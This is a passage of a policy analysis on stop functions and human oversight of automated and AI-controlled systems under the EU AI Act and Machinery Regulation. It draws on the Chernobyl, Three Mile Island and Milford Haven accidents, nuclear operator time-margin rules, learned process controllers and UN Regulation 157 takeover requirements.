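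Hand-held and hand-guided machines do not need an emergency stop, and neither do machines on which one "would not lessen the risk", either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. For example, an emergency stop would not shorten the stopping time of a machine whose normal stop is already as fast as physically possible. These machines still need a normal stop control that can bring them safely to rest.

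This exception is better than "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 because a machine manufacturer can leave out the emergency stop only for one of two stated reasons. An inspector can check both by measuring the stopping time and working out what the danger requires.

The Machinery Regulation is also clearer about what has to stop. Where machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. The same rule, applied to the waterworks controller, would cover the pumps as well as the software.

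Article 14(4)(e) is stronger than the machinery clause on the condition a system is left in, because it requires a halt "in a safe state". The machinery clause mainly covers the act of stopping, and the rules on what happens next are spread across the rest of Annex III. A stopped part must not drift in a way that creates a risk. A power cut must not make a machine drop what it is holding. Woodworking machines need an automatic brake if someone could touch the tool while it runs down, and a crop sprayer must not leak pesticide after the operator stops spraying.

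Like Article 14, the Machinery Regulation sets no response time for the person who presses the stop button. But if an operator starting a machine cannot check that nobody is in the danger zone, the machine must usually give a warning first, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. A comparable rule for stops would require the manufacturer to show that a person can notice the danger and reach the control before the harm occurs.

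The Regulation sets stricter requirements for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle in a warehouse. A remote supervisor must receive alerts about dangers that need intervention and a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to run while this supervisory function is inactive.

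### Questions for the machinery rules on AI

The Commission must add requirements for AI in machinery to Annex III through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation. These acts must give protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Either Parliament or the Council can block an act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two months.

The Commission will have to decide how the two stop rules fit together. If it copies Article 14(4)(e) into Annex III, a manufacturer who qualifies for the "would not lessen the risk" exception may still have to provide another way to interrupt the AI. The best solution would be to keep the exception but require the manufacturer to identify what the operator can do instead.

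It must also settle whether "the system" that halts is the software or the whole machine. Annex III points towards the whole machine, and a narrower definition would weaken existing protection.

Under Annex III, nothing in the control system may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Control systems that change their own behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. These rules do not expressly require a stopping circuit separate from the AI, but a manufacturer would find it hard to prove that learned software can never interfere with a stop that runs through it.

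Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. European bodies are still drafting the one on human oversight, which could therefore settle some of these questions in practice.

### How Chernobyl reached an unfamiliar state

A conveyor belt's emergency stop can easily meet the requirement to work "without creating additional risks", but the same requirement would have ruled out the emergency shutdown at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. On 26 April 1986 an operator pressed AZ-5, the shutdown button of the plant's fourth reactor, and the reactor was destroyed within seconds. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7, is the main official account. In it, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 report and reprinted the findings of a Soviet commission that had re-examined the causes.

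A reactor's power depends on its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. Control rods lower reactivity by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. In the Chernobyl design, the cooling water also absorbed neutrons, so reactivity could rise when the water turned to steam. Higher reactivity produced more heat, which produced more steam. This feedback was much stronger when few control rods were in the core.

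The staff were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could drive the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They started reducing power early on 25 April, but that afternoon the Kiev grid controller asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at about half power until late evening. After a power reduction, xenon-135 builds up in the core. It is a by-product of the reaction and absorbs neutrons strongly, which lowers the power further.

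At 00:28, as the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 MW of heat to 30 MW. Nobody has fully explained why. The operators pulled out control rods to counteract the xenon but could raise the power to only 200 MW, about 6 per cent of the reactor's full output. They had planned to run the test at 700 MW but went ahead at 200 MW.

By then the reactor's operating reactivity margin was far below the minimum. The margin expresses the absorption provided by the control rods still in the core as a number of standard rods. The procedures required the operators to shut the reactor down if it fell to 15, and calculations after the accident put it at 8 just before the test. The operators probably did not know the figure, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes. They had also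 run the reactor below 15 for about six hours the previous morning without incident.

The operators thought the margin was for keeping the power evenly spread through a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

### Why the shutdown button added reactivity

Each main control rod had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing section. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, which made the rod more effective. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed out the water beneath it, reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing section could get there.

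The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second and took 18 seconds to go all the way in. At that speed, the graphite would need

$$\frac{1.25}{0.4} \approx 3 \text{ seconds}$$

to push out the lower column of water.

The effect was dangerous because the operators had raised nearly all the rods, and because xenon in the middle of the core made the upper and lower halves behave almost like separate reactors. As the rods went in, they reduced the reaction at the top and increased it at the bottom.

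The test began at 01:23:04. According to the Soviet commission, the power did not rise over the next 36 seconds, and nothing required the operators to intervene. One of them pressed AZ-5 at 01:23:40, and the commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, the instruments signalled that the power was rising too fast, and six seconds after that, a ruptured fuel channel. In the commission's reconstruction, burst channels raised the pressure around the core and partly detached the heavy plate above it, jamming the rods about halfway down.

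The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably, but not certainly, decisive. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives the other main explanation, that the slowing pumps let water boil at the bottom of the core and the steam set off the rise in power. The recorded power counts against this, as do Soviet and American calculations that the slowing pumps had little effect on reactivity. But one Soviet institute calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel. The commission rejected that result because small changes in the assumed starting conditions made a large difference. In another model, varying the initial distribution of power by 20 per cent changed the power reached after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level.

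The precise trigger matters less for a stop rule than the commission's tentative finding that, from about 00:30, any use of the emergency shutdown would have damaged the core. The commission wanted further studies to confirm this. If it was right, the operators worked for 53 minutes without a usable stop function and had no way of knowing.

A crew could also have reached that state without breaking a rule. The commission described a reactor at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods, whose automatic systems cut the power in response to a fault. About an hour later, with the reactor at 200 to 300 MW, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods, and a shutdown could then have had the same result.

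### The warning from Ignalina and the dispute over blame

Soviet engineers had measured the effect in late 1983, when they started up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. The chief designer told other plants that it would limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 of the 211, but nobody added the limit to the operating procedures. The commission calculated that the limit would still have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. Engineers proposed redesigning the rods, but the designer had not changed them before the accident. According to the IAEA, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

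At an IAEA meeting in August 1986, the Soviet delegation blamed the Chernobyl accident on an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff and did not mention the rod problem. The agency's advisers found the account plausible and largely adopted it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals also endorsed the emphasis on human error while trying to assure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. A Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, to ten years in prison.

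The 1992 report withdrew or qualified several of the charges.

| Charge in 1986 | Assessment in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 MW, against the rules | No such rule existed, although there should have been one |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The procedures allowed this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
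| They disabled the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised this and it did not affect the accident, but leaving the system off for so long showed a poor attitude to safety |
| They let the reactivity margin fall too low | They did, but it mattered for reasons they had not known |

The IAEA's advisers still judged some of the operators' actions harshly. The operators had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and had left the rods where they would have acted slowly even without the graphite problem.

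Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected parts of the revised account too. He disputed the claim that a high flow of coolant had brought the water entering the core close to boiling and made the reactor unstable. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but the Soviet commission had thought that the extra pumps, if anything, hindered the runaway.

The operators broke a rule about the margin, and they should have abandoned the test. But even an operator who breaks a rule can reasonably expect the emergency button to shut the reactor down. The designers knew that it might not, could have fixed the fault and did not warn the operators. The designers and the authorities that approved the design therefore bear the larger share of the blame. Four and a half years after the accident, Soviet scientists who had helped to oversee these reactors accepted that "the safety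 of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions".

The remaining reactors of this type received physical changes as well as new instructions. Engineers removed the water columns beneath the graphite and installed an emergency system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds. They also added a display of the margin to the control room.

### A reactor that still needs cooling

Stopping the reactor caused the harm at Chernobyl. A stop can also work perfectly and leave a hazard that still needs attention, as when the cut-out switches left flight 302 badly out of trim, or when a driverless car halts in a motorway lane. Nuclear reactors are the clearest example of such a hazard because physicists can calculate its size.

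Once the control rods have ended the chain reaction, the radioactive products of earlier fission continue to decay and give off heat. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation for this decay heat in the 1940s. If a reactor has run at a steady power $P_0$ for $T$ seconds, its heat output $t$ seconds after shutdown is roughly

$$P(t) \approx 0.066\,P_0\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

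Take a reactor that has produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, $t$ is 3,600, and

$$P \approx 0.066 \times 3{,}000 \times (0.194 - 0.032) \approx 32 \text{ MW}$$

An hour after shutdown, the reactor still produces about 32 MW of heat. This is about 1 per cent of full power, but it can boil away some 14 kilograms of water every second, or about 50 tonnes an hour. The output falls slowly, to about 14 MW after a day and nearly 8 MW after a week. Textbooks use slightly different constants in the decay-heat formula, and a common alternative gives 30 MW after the first hour, but this makes no practical difference to the conclusion.

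People or machines therefore have to keep water flowing long after the reactor has stopped. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled the power for their cooling, and three of them melted down. The Chernobyl test addressed the same problem by checking whether the turbine could keep pumps running during a power failure. The reactor had been in service since December 1983 without passing that test.

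A safe state, as defined here, needs no further action, so a reactor that still depends on pumps after its chain reaction ends is not yet in one. Its designer could still truthfully make a limited claim, such as that the reactor can go eight hours without power or human help and stay undamaged. Operators would then know how long they had to restore cooling, and an inspector could check whether that is long enough.

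### What a designer must prove

"Halt in a safe state" is a claim about every condition in which someone might press the button. Let $R$ be the set of conditions the equipment can get into, $S$ the set of conditions that cause no harm, and $\varphi(t,x)$ the condition of the equipment $t$ seconds after a stop that began in condition $x$. The claim is true only if

$$\varphi(t,x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } t \geq 0$$

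At Chernobyl, this condition failed within seconds for any $x$ with nearly all the rods raised. A reactor without cooling meets the condition at first but fails it hours later. Pressing the button once in normal operation and checking that the machine has stopped tests only one value of $x$ and a few minutes of $t$.

The designer has to begin with $R$, which must include conditions caused by faults, foreseeable mistakes and the automation's own actions. An operating manual is a poor guide to $R$, because people do not always follow manuals and Chernobyl's procedures permitted dangerous states. The worst case may not be full load. The Soviet commission found that low power had been the most dangerous range and that the design documents did not analyze its safety.

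No one can test every condition, so the proof has to combine calculation with tests at the extremes. It should show that the hazard starts to fall as soon as someone presses the button, since a shutdown that raises a reactor's power for the first three seconds can destroy the reactor. It should also state how long the halted equipment stays safe and what it needs during that time.

If the analysis finds a condition in which stopping is dangerous, the designer should first try to change the equipment so that the stop works safely there too. The next best choice is an automatic limit that keeps the equipment out of that condition. A written warning to operators is the weakest remedy, and the operators at Chernobyl did not receive one.

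An AI controller makes $R$ harder to define because it may choose combinations of settings that no human operator would have tried. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving systems to stay within a defined task and movement space. If a simple, separate device enforces those boundaries, the designer can prove that the stop works everywhere inside them without predicting what the software will do.

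## Control-room operators and rules on response time

Operators of nuclear plants and refineries often have minutes or hours to respond to a fault, while a pilot may have only seconds. But at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, operators had hours and still failed. The nuclear and chemical industries have the most developed rules on when a plant's safety may depend on an operator acting in time.

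### Three Mile Island: overriding a system that worked

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to reduce pressure in the cooling system failed to close, and cooling water drained out through it. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident, and that deficient training, poor procedures and a badly designed control room had left them unprepared.

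A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed and overlooked other signs of the leak.

Pumps that inject emergency cooling water had started automatically. Within minutes the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, at a specified level, and the water was rising. If the system filled completely, it would have no cushion of steam left to absorb changes in pressure. But the level was rising because water was escaping from the top of the tank while steam formed elsewhere. More than a third of the cooling water was lost in the first 100 minutes. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The commission concluded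 that the emergency pumps would have prevented this, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them running.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until a supervisor who had just come in for the next shift worked out what was wrong and had a backup valve closed. Bainbridge's operators needed time to get a feel for the process before they took it over, but this supervisor had an advantage as a newcomer, perhaps because he had not spent two hours believing the valve was shut.

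The operators at Three Mile Island responded quickly but wrongly by overriding an automatic system that was right, so time was not the main problem. Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override the system they oversee. They need this ability because the next automatic system may be wrong, but it protects people only if the overseer can tell whether the system is right.

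Another crew had faced the same fault 18 months earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressuriser level was rising. But they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and there were no serious consequences. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that the core might well have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

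The regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then put more weight on training and control-room design. In 1987 it required plants to have simulators for testing operators and periodically retraining them, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*, a paper on the NRC's research into operator performance. Soon after the accident, the NRC had also told plants with this type of reactor to keep the emergency pumps running until instruments showed that the coolant was safely below boiling point. This kind of rule is useful to overseers because it specifies which measurement justifies an override.

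### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe in the system that carries waste gas to the refinery's flare, then ignited and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, a low number partly because it was a Sunday.

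After the storm, an outlet valve on one of the vessels stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, and the excess passed into the flare system, which could not handle that much liquid, and a corroded pipe gave way. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, listed the failures in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. They included inadequate maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed. The control-room screens did not give the operators an overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

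In the last eleven minutes, the two operators on the unit faced 275 alarms. That is

$$\frac{11 \times 60}{275} = 2.4 \text{ seconds}$$

per alarm, or just under five seconds each if they shared them perfectly. Nobody can read an alarm, relate it to the others and choose a response at that rate, so for most of those eleven minutes the alarms added work without adding information. Industry guidance published five years later, known as EEMUA 191, recommends that an operator should receive no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

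The operators had about five hours after the first disturbance, and for most of that time a shutdown would have prevented the explosion. But they were trying to recover the unit, and every new alarm gave them another local problem to solve. A stop function helps only if somebody decides to use it. A written rule would have taken some of this decision away from the operators, for example by requiring a shutdown if they could not account for the liquid flowing into a vessel.

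In both accidents, valve indications misled the operators and alarms buried the useful evidence. A test of human oversight should therefore include a false indication, because an operator who responds well to a correct alarm may fail when the screen shows nothing wrong.

### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Nobody can rerun an accident to see whether the operators would have done better with less automation. Laboratory experiments can address this question by giving people different amounts of automated help and then taking it away. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the versions of each task by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over more of the work or moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

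They then calculated how closely performance followed that ranking, on a scale from +1 (performance always improves with more automation) to −1 (it always gets worse). While the automation worked, the average was +0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across the nine experiments that measured this. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation. The researchers called this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

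The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers who worry about manual recovery to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. But the reported figure for manual performance in these experiments, −0.90, matches the average of only two of them, so it is weak support for a design rule.

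Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic nuclear simulators, doubted that the result applies to real control rooms. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. In another, the degree of automation made no difference to air traffic controllers' performance on any measure.

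In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) describe a study of licensed nuclear crews working through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. A computerised system gave the crews varying amounts of help. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and their measured awareness of the situation improved.

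Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis replied, with another colleague, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, while the computerised procedures kept working. It's hardly surprising that better help with a fault does not make people worse at dealing with it. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings mattered, rather than what the readings were. The crews reported feeling more out of touch with more automation, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.

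The reply is persuasive about what the experiment tested, but it does not supply the missing evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. In the simulator study, trained crews with working automated procedures handled a valve that stuck open at least as well as crews without them. Operators at Three Mile Island failed to handle the same fault. The experiments therefore give no general reason to prefer less automation in a control room, but they do give a reason to test what crews do when the automation is wrong or missing.

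### Keeping process-control skills

Process plants are hard to practise on. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) explain that a plant's variables respond slowly to an operator's actions and depend on one another, which makes it hard to see what caused what. A start-up or an emergency may also occur only once in several years.

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank tested ways of preserving these skills in two experiments, each with 68 people who learned to start up a simulated process plant. Some participants later had a refresher. In the first experiment, one group practised the procedure again and another was tested on performing it. Both refreshers helped people retain the skill, although the test was more mentally demanding. In the second, participants rehearsed the steps mentally or took a written test on them. These cheaper refreshers helped people remember the procedure, but remembering it doesn't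 mean they could carry it out.

These experiments lasted a few weeks, so they don't measure how much skill an operator keeps after a year of working with a reliable controller. The participants were also beginners, who probably forget faster than people with ten years at the panel. The results still support brief refreshers, and suggest that an employer who wants to preserve a skill should have people perform it.

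Field evidence is just beginning to appear. *What should I do now?* reports two small studies in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians refreshed emergency skills in virtual reality, and in the other, 45 people practised teamwork skills in three sessions of a game played at work. Both programmes showed potential to counteract skill decay under working conditions. The paper also notes that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. A deployer of AI in a chemical plant therefore can't rely on an industry norm for how often operators should practise, and Article 26(2) of the AI Act sets no interval either.

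### When a plant may count on its operators

Nuclear regulators limit how soon after a fault a plant's safety analysis may rely on operators to prevent harm. The usual European practice is to count on no operator action for the first 30 minutes, so automatic or passive systems must keep the plant safe on their own until then. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) states this rule in its reference levels. A plant that needs its operators to act sooner has to justify the exception, provide clear written procedures and have crews practise them regularly in a full-scope simulator.

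The thirty-minute figure is a convention, and a crew may need five minutes for one fault and two hours for another. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island would have met a rule of this kind, since they started without operator help. The rule gives operators time to think but doesn't stop them from interfering during that time.

American guidance asks for a calculation. Chapter 18 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, also known as NUREG-0800, includes guidance on manual actions that a plant wants to credit. It grew out of a concern that matters for AI too, namely that one software fault could disable all copies of a digital protection system at once and leave the operators as the backup. The applicant works through four stages:

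1. It calculates the time available from an analysis of the fault, and estimates the time required by breaking the crew's task into steps. The time available must be longer, with a margin for error.
2. It checks the estimate by another method, such as walking operators through the task at a mock-up.
3. It times real crews in a full-scope simulator. Each crew has to finish within the time available, with the margin included.
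4. It keeps checking that the result still holds as the plant, the procedures and the staff change.

The NRC published separate guidance on fires, NUREG-1852, in 2007. The problem was familiar from a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the first reactor's emergency cooling. The operators released the reactor's pressure by hand and kept the fuel covered using pumps meant for other purposes. Their takeover was impressive, but a regulator should not assume that the next crew would improvise as well.

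NUREG-1852 calls an action feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, and reliable if there is also enough extra time to cover slower crews and conditions that a drill can't reproduce, such as smoke. An expert panel suggested that the time available should be about twice the time measured in a demonstration. Operators also need working indicators, accessible equipment, a way to communicate, written procedures and enough colleagues on shift.

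In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would start, then lower that estimate for each independent safeguard. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, they can generally claim at most a tenfold reduction for an operator's response to an ordinary alarm. To claim more, they would have to build the alarm to the standard of a dedicated safety system.

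Suppose, for example, that a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards, and the company accepts one overflow in 10,000 years. With the alarm and the operator, the estimate becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 100 years. Automatic trips, relief valves or other equipment must supply the remaining factor of 100. A second alarm to the same operator adds nothing, because whatever kept the operator from responding to the first will probably affect the second as well.

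The tenfold credit also requires that the fault causing the danger does not disable the alarm, and that the operator has training, a defined response and enough time. A common rule of thumb is at least ten minutes for a simple action from the control room. On this basis, a company could not honestly have claimed any credit for the alarms at Milford Haven.

| Practice | Credit for the operator | What the plant has to show |
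|---|---|---|
| European nuclear | Normally none in the first 30 minutes | For earlier action, a justification, written procedures and regular simulator practice |
| US nuclear | Full credit if the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin | An analysis, timed crews and continued checks |
| Process industry | At most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary alarm | An independent alarm, a defined response, training and enough time |

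The control-room rules all require anyone who wants to rely on a person to show that the person can respond in time. But under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider can count a person as a safeguard without showing how often that person would succeed.

### A worked time margin

Consider an invented waterworks. A pump fault makes the level in a treatment tank rise by 3 centimetres a minute, and the water causes damage once it has risen 36 centimetres above its usual level. The operators have

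$$T_{\text{available}} = \frac{36}{3} = 12 \text{ minutes}$$

In drills the crew takes 2 minutes to detect the fault, 6 to diagnose it and decide what to do, and 3 to start a standby pump and stop the faulty one. The time required is 11 minutes, which leaves a margin of one minute, so the crew succeeds.

The company then installs an optimiser, a program that adjusts the settings continuously to save energy. It learns that a fuller tank reduces pumping costs and keeps the level 12 centimetres higher. The same fault now leaves

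$$T_{\text{available}} = \frac{36 - 12}{3} = 8 \text{ minutes}$$

The time margin is now minus three minutes, so the operators can no longer prevent the damage. The crew is as competent as before, the stop function hasn't changed, and the optimiser never did anything its designers would call a malfunction.

A faster switch would not help much, since detection and diagnosis alone take 8 minutes. An alarm that identified the faulty pump might cut diagnosis from 6 minutes to 2, which would restore a margin of one minute. The company could also limit the optimiser to raising the level by a few centimetres, or fit an automatic trip that works without the crew. The trip is the best choice, because a one-minute margin was never comfortable. Under the expert panel's rule of doubling the measured time, the crew would have needed 22 minutes, so regulators who use that rule would have rejected the arrangement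 even before the optimiser was introduced.

Operators' loss of skill could cause the same failure without any change in the tank. If two years of smooth automatic running lengthened diagnosis from 6 minutes to 8, the crew would need 13 minutes in total but have only 12.

### Learned controllers that hand back to fixed rules

Optimisers of this kind are already common. In *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, Kluge, Nazir and Manca (2014) treated two established methods, model predictive control and real-time optimisation, as a source of added complexity for operators. Both use a mathematical model of the plant to keep adjusting it towards its best operating point. In the past, operators could learn what they needed to know about the process from fewer actions, mostly out in the plant. A learned controller can add to this complexity, because it may choose settings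 in ways that the operators' training did not cover.

The best-known learned controller runs the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings, which the operators checked and applied. The operators found this took too much effort, so the developers gave the system direct control, a change they announced in August 2018. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operators changed from a gate to a switch. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible settings would affect energy use, then chose the best ones that met the safety limits. Google reported energy savings of about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after nine months.

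The system had several safeguards against its own mistakes. It discarded settings in which it had low confidence. The local control system checked each instruction against limits the operators had set before carrying it out. The developers also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. In the invented waterworks, the narrower range would have kept the 12 minutes from shrinking.

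Operators could turn off AI control at any time. When they did, or when the system detected a problem, conventional rules much like those that run ordinary plants took over the cooling, so nobody had to run it by hand straight away. This left operators in a far better position than the 737 MAX cut-out switches left pilots, because the operators had time to find out what had gone wrong.

The fixed rules that take over from the AI have to work from whatever condition it has left the plant in, and somebody has to update them when the equipment changes. Rules that nobody has used for two years can fail much as an unpractised operator can, so the company should hand control back to them regularly, at quiet times. The fallback starts only if somebody or something notices the need for it, so a confident error by the AI inside the permitted limits would not trigger it. In a data centre such an error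 would usually waste electricity, but in a chemical plant it could spoil a product or leave operators less time to respond.

Chemical companies have begun to use learned controllers to run the process itself. In 2022 a system by the Japanese engineering company Yokogawa ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days without human control, and the plant adopted it permanently the next year. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand, from experience, because conventional automation could not handle the task. This follows Bainbridge's sequence, in which automation replaces the practice that people need to take over from it. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its learned controllers were running part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia for the oil company Aramco, with lower use of steam and chemicals and less manual intervention. Less manual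 intervention is good for production, but it should worry training managers because operators get less practice. Company announcements like this rarely give figures on how well operators manage once the controller is off.

### The nuclear method as evidence of effective oversight

Article 14 gives no test of "effective" oversight. The American nuclear method could serve as one for systems that control physical processes. A provider would list the ways its controller can fail and calculate how long operators would have to respond in each case. The deployer would then time its own crews' responses. Both sets of figures would go into the technical file, where an authority could check them before an accident.

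The method also avoids the dispute about degrees of automation, because it measures crews on the plant they will run. The crews will pass if Jamieson and Skraaning are right that professionals cope well, but they will take longer when the automation fails if the lumberjack effect occurs in control rooms.

The main weakness of timing operators on a list of faults is that the list may omit important ones. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and paid little attention to small ones like the stuck valve, even though a major study in 1974 had shown that small breaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island calculated from that study that an accident of this kind should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. Engineers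 who had timed operators only on large breaks would not have learned how they would respond to the accident on 28 March. The list is harder to write for a learned controller, because its failures may not resemble a broken part. A partial remedy is to identify which combinations of plant settings would be dangerous, regardless of why the controller chose them.

Timing alone would also miss harmful interventions, because the method measures only whether the crew completes a required action soon enough. The tests should therefore include some faults where the crew should leave the automation running, and others where an indicator is false. Some tests should also be unannounced, because crews who know a test is coming will do better than they would on an ordinary night shift, as the 2013 experiment with airline pilots found.

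The obvious objection is cost, because the law requires nuclear plants to have a full-scope simulator, while most waterworks and factories have nothing similar. Even the nuclear industry struggles to get enough data. The NRC has drawn on controlled experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, a database of crews' training sessions, and studies of novices outside the nuclear field. It reports that each source has strengths and weaknesses. It has since added its own test facility, which uses both novices and people who have run real plants.

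A smaller plant could begin with a cheaper test. In an afternoon, an engineer can walk each shift through a fault at the real control panel, with recorded data on the screens, and time the response. If the crews need 10 minutes and the process leaves them two hours, the margin is ample and the plant does not need a simulator to show it. If the margin is only a few minutes, the company has to choose between paying for a proper simulation and installing an automatic trip, which will often be cheaper. The trip would also serve the aim of Article 14, since the plant would no longer depend on the crew being fast enough.

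The method is of little use for systems that make recommendations about people. An official who reviews a benefit decision has no physical deadline, and the hard part is judging whether the recommendation is right. Timing could still expose a common failure, in which an employer gives a reviewer 40 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read.

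## Automated driving: a ten-second takeover and an automatic stop

Nuclear regulators can require a plant to time its own crews, but testing every car buyer in a simulator is impractical. International rules for automated driving therefore give an ordinary driver, who may be reading or watching a film, a minimum time to take over. They also require the car to stop by itself if nobody does.

### From the driver check to the automatic stop

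The first of these rules, UN Regulation No. 157, came into force on 22 January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, in practice motorways. While active, such a system performs the driving task instead of the driver, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

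*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), as amended in 2022, requires the car to check continuously that a driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it has not, it gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take back control.

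The car also issues a transition demand when it detects a fault or meets something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or bad weather. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing.

The takeover demand consists of a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and include a vibration or similar physical cue. Any film or game on the car's built-in screens stops at once. The car keeps driving and may slow down. The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, and looking mainly at the road counts as attentive.

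If the driver does not respond to the takeover demand, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which automatically brings it to a stop. The manoeuvre may not start until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4.0 metres per second squared, which is firm but less than emergency braking. It must stop in the least risky place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its current lane. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the car does not move again until somebody drives it.

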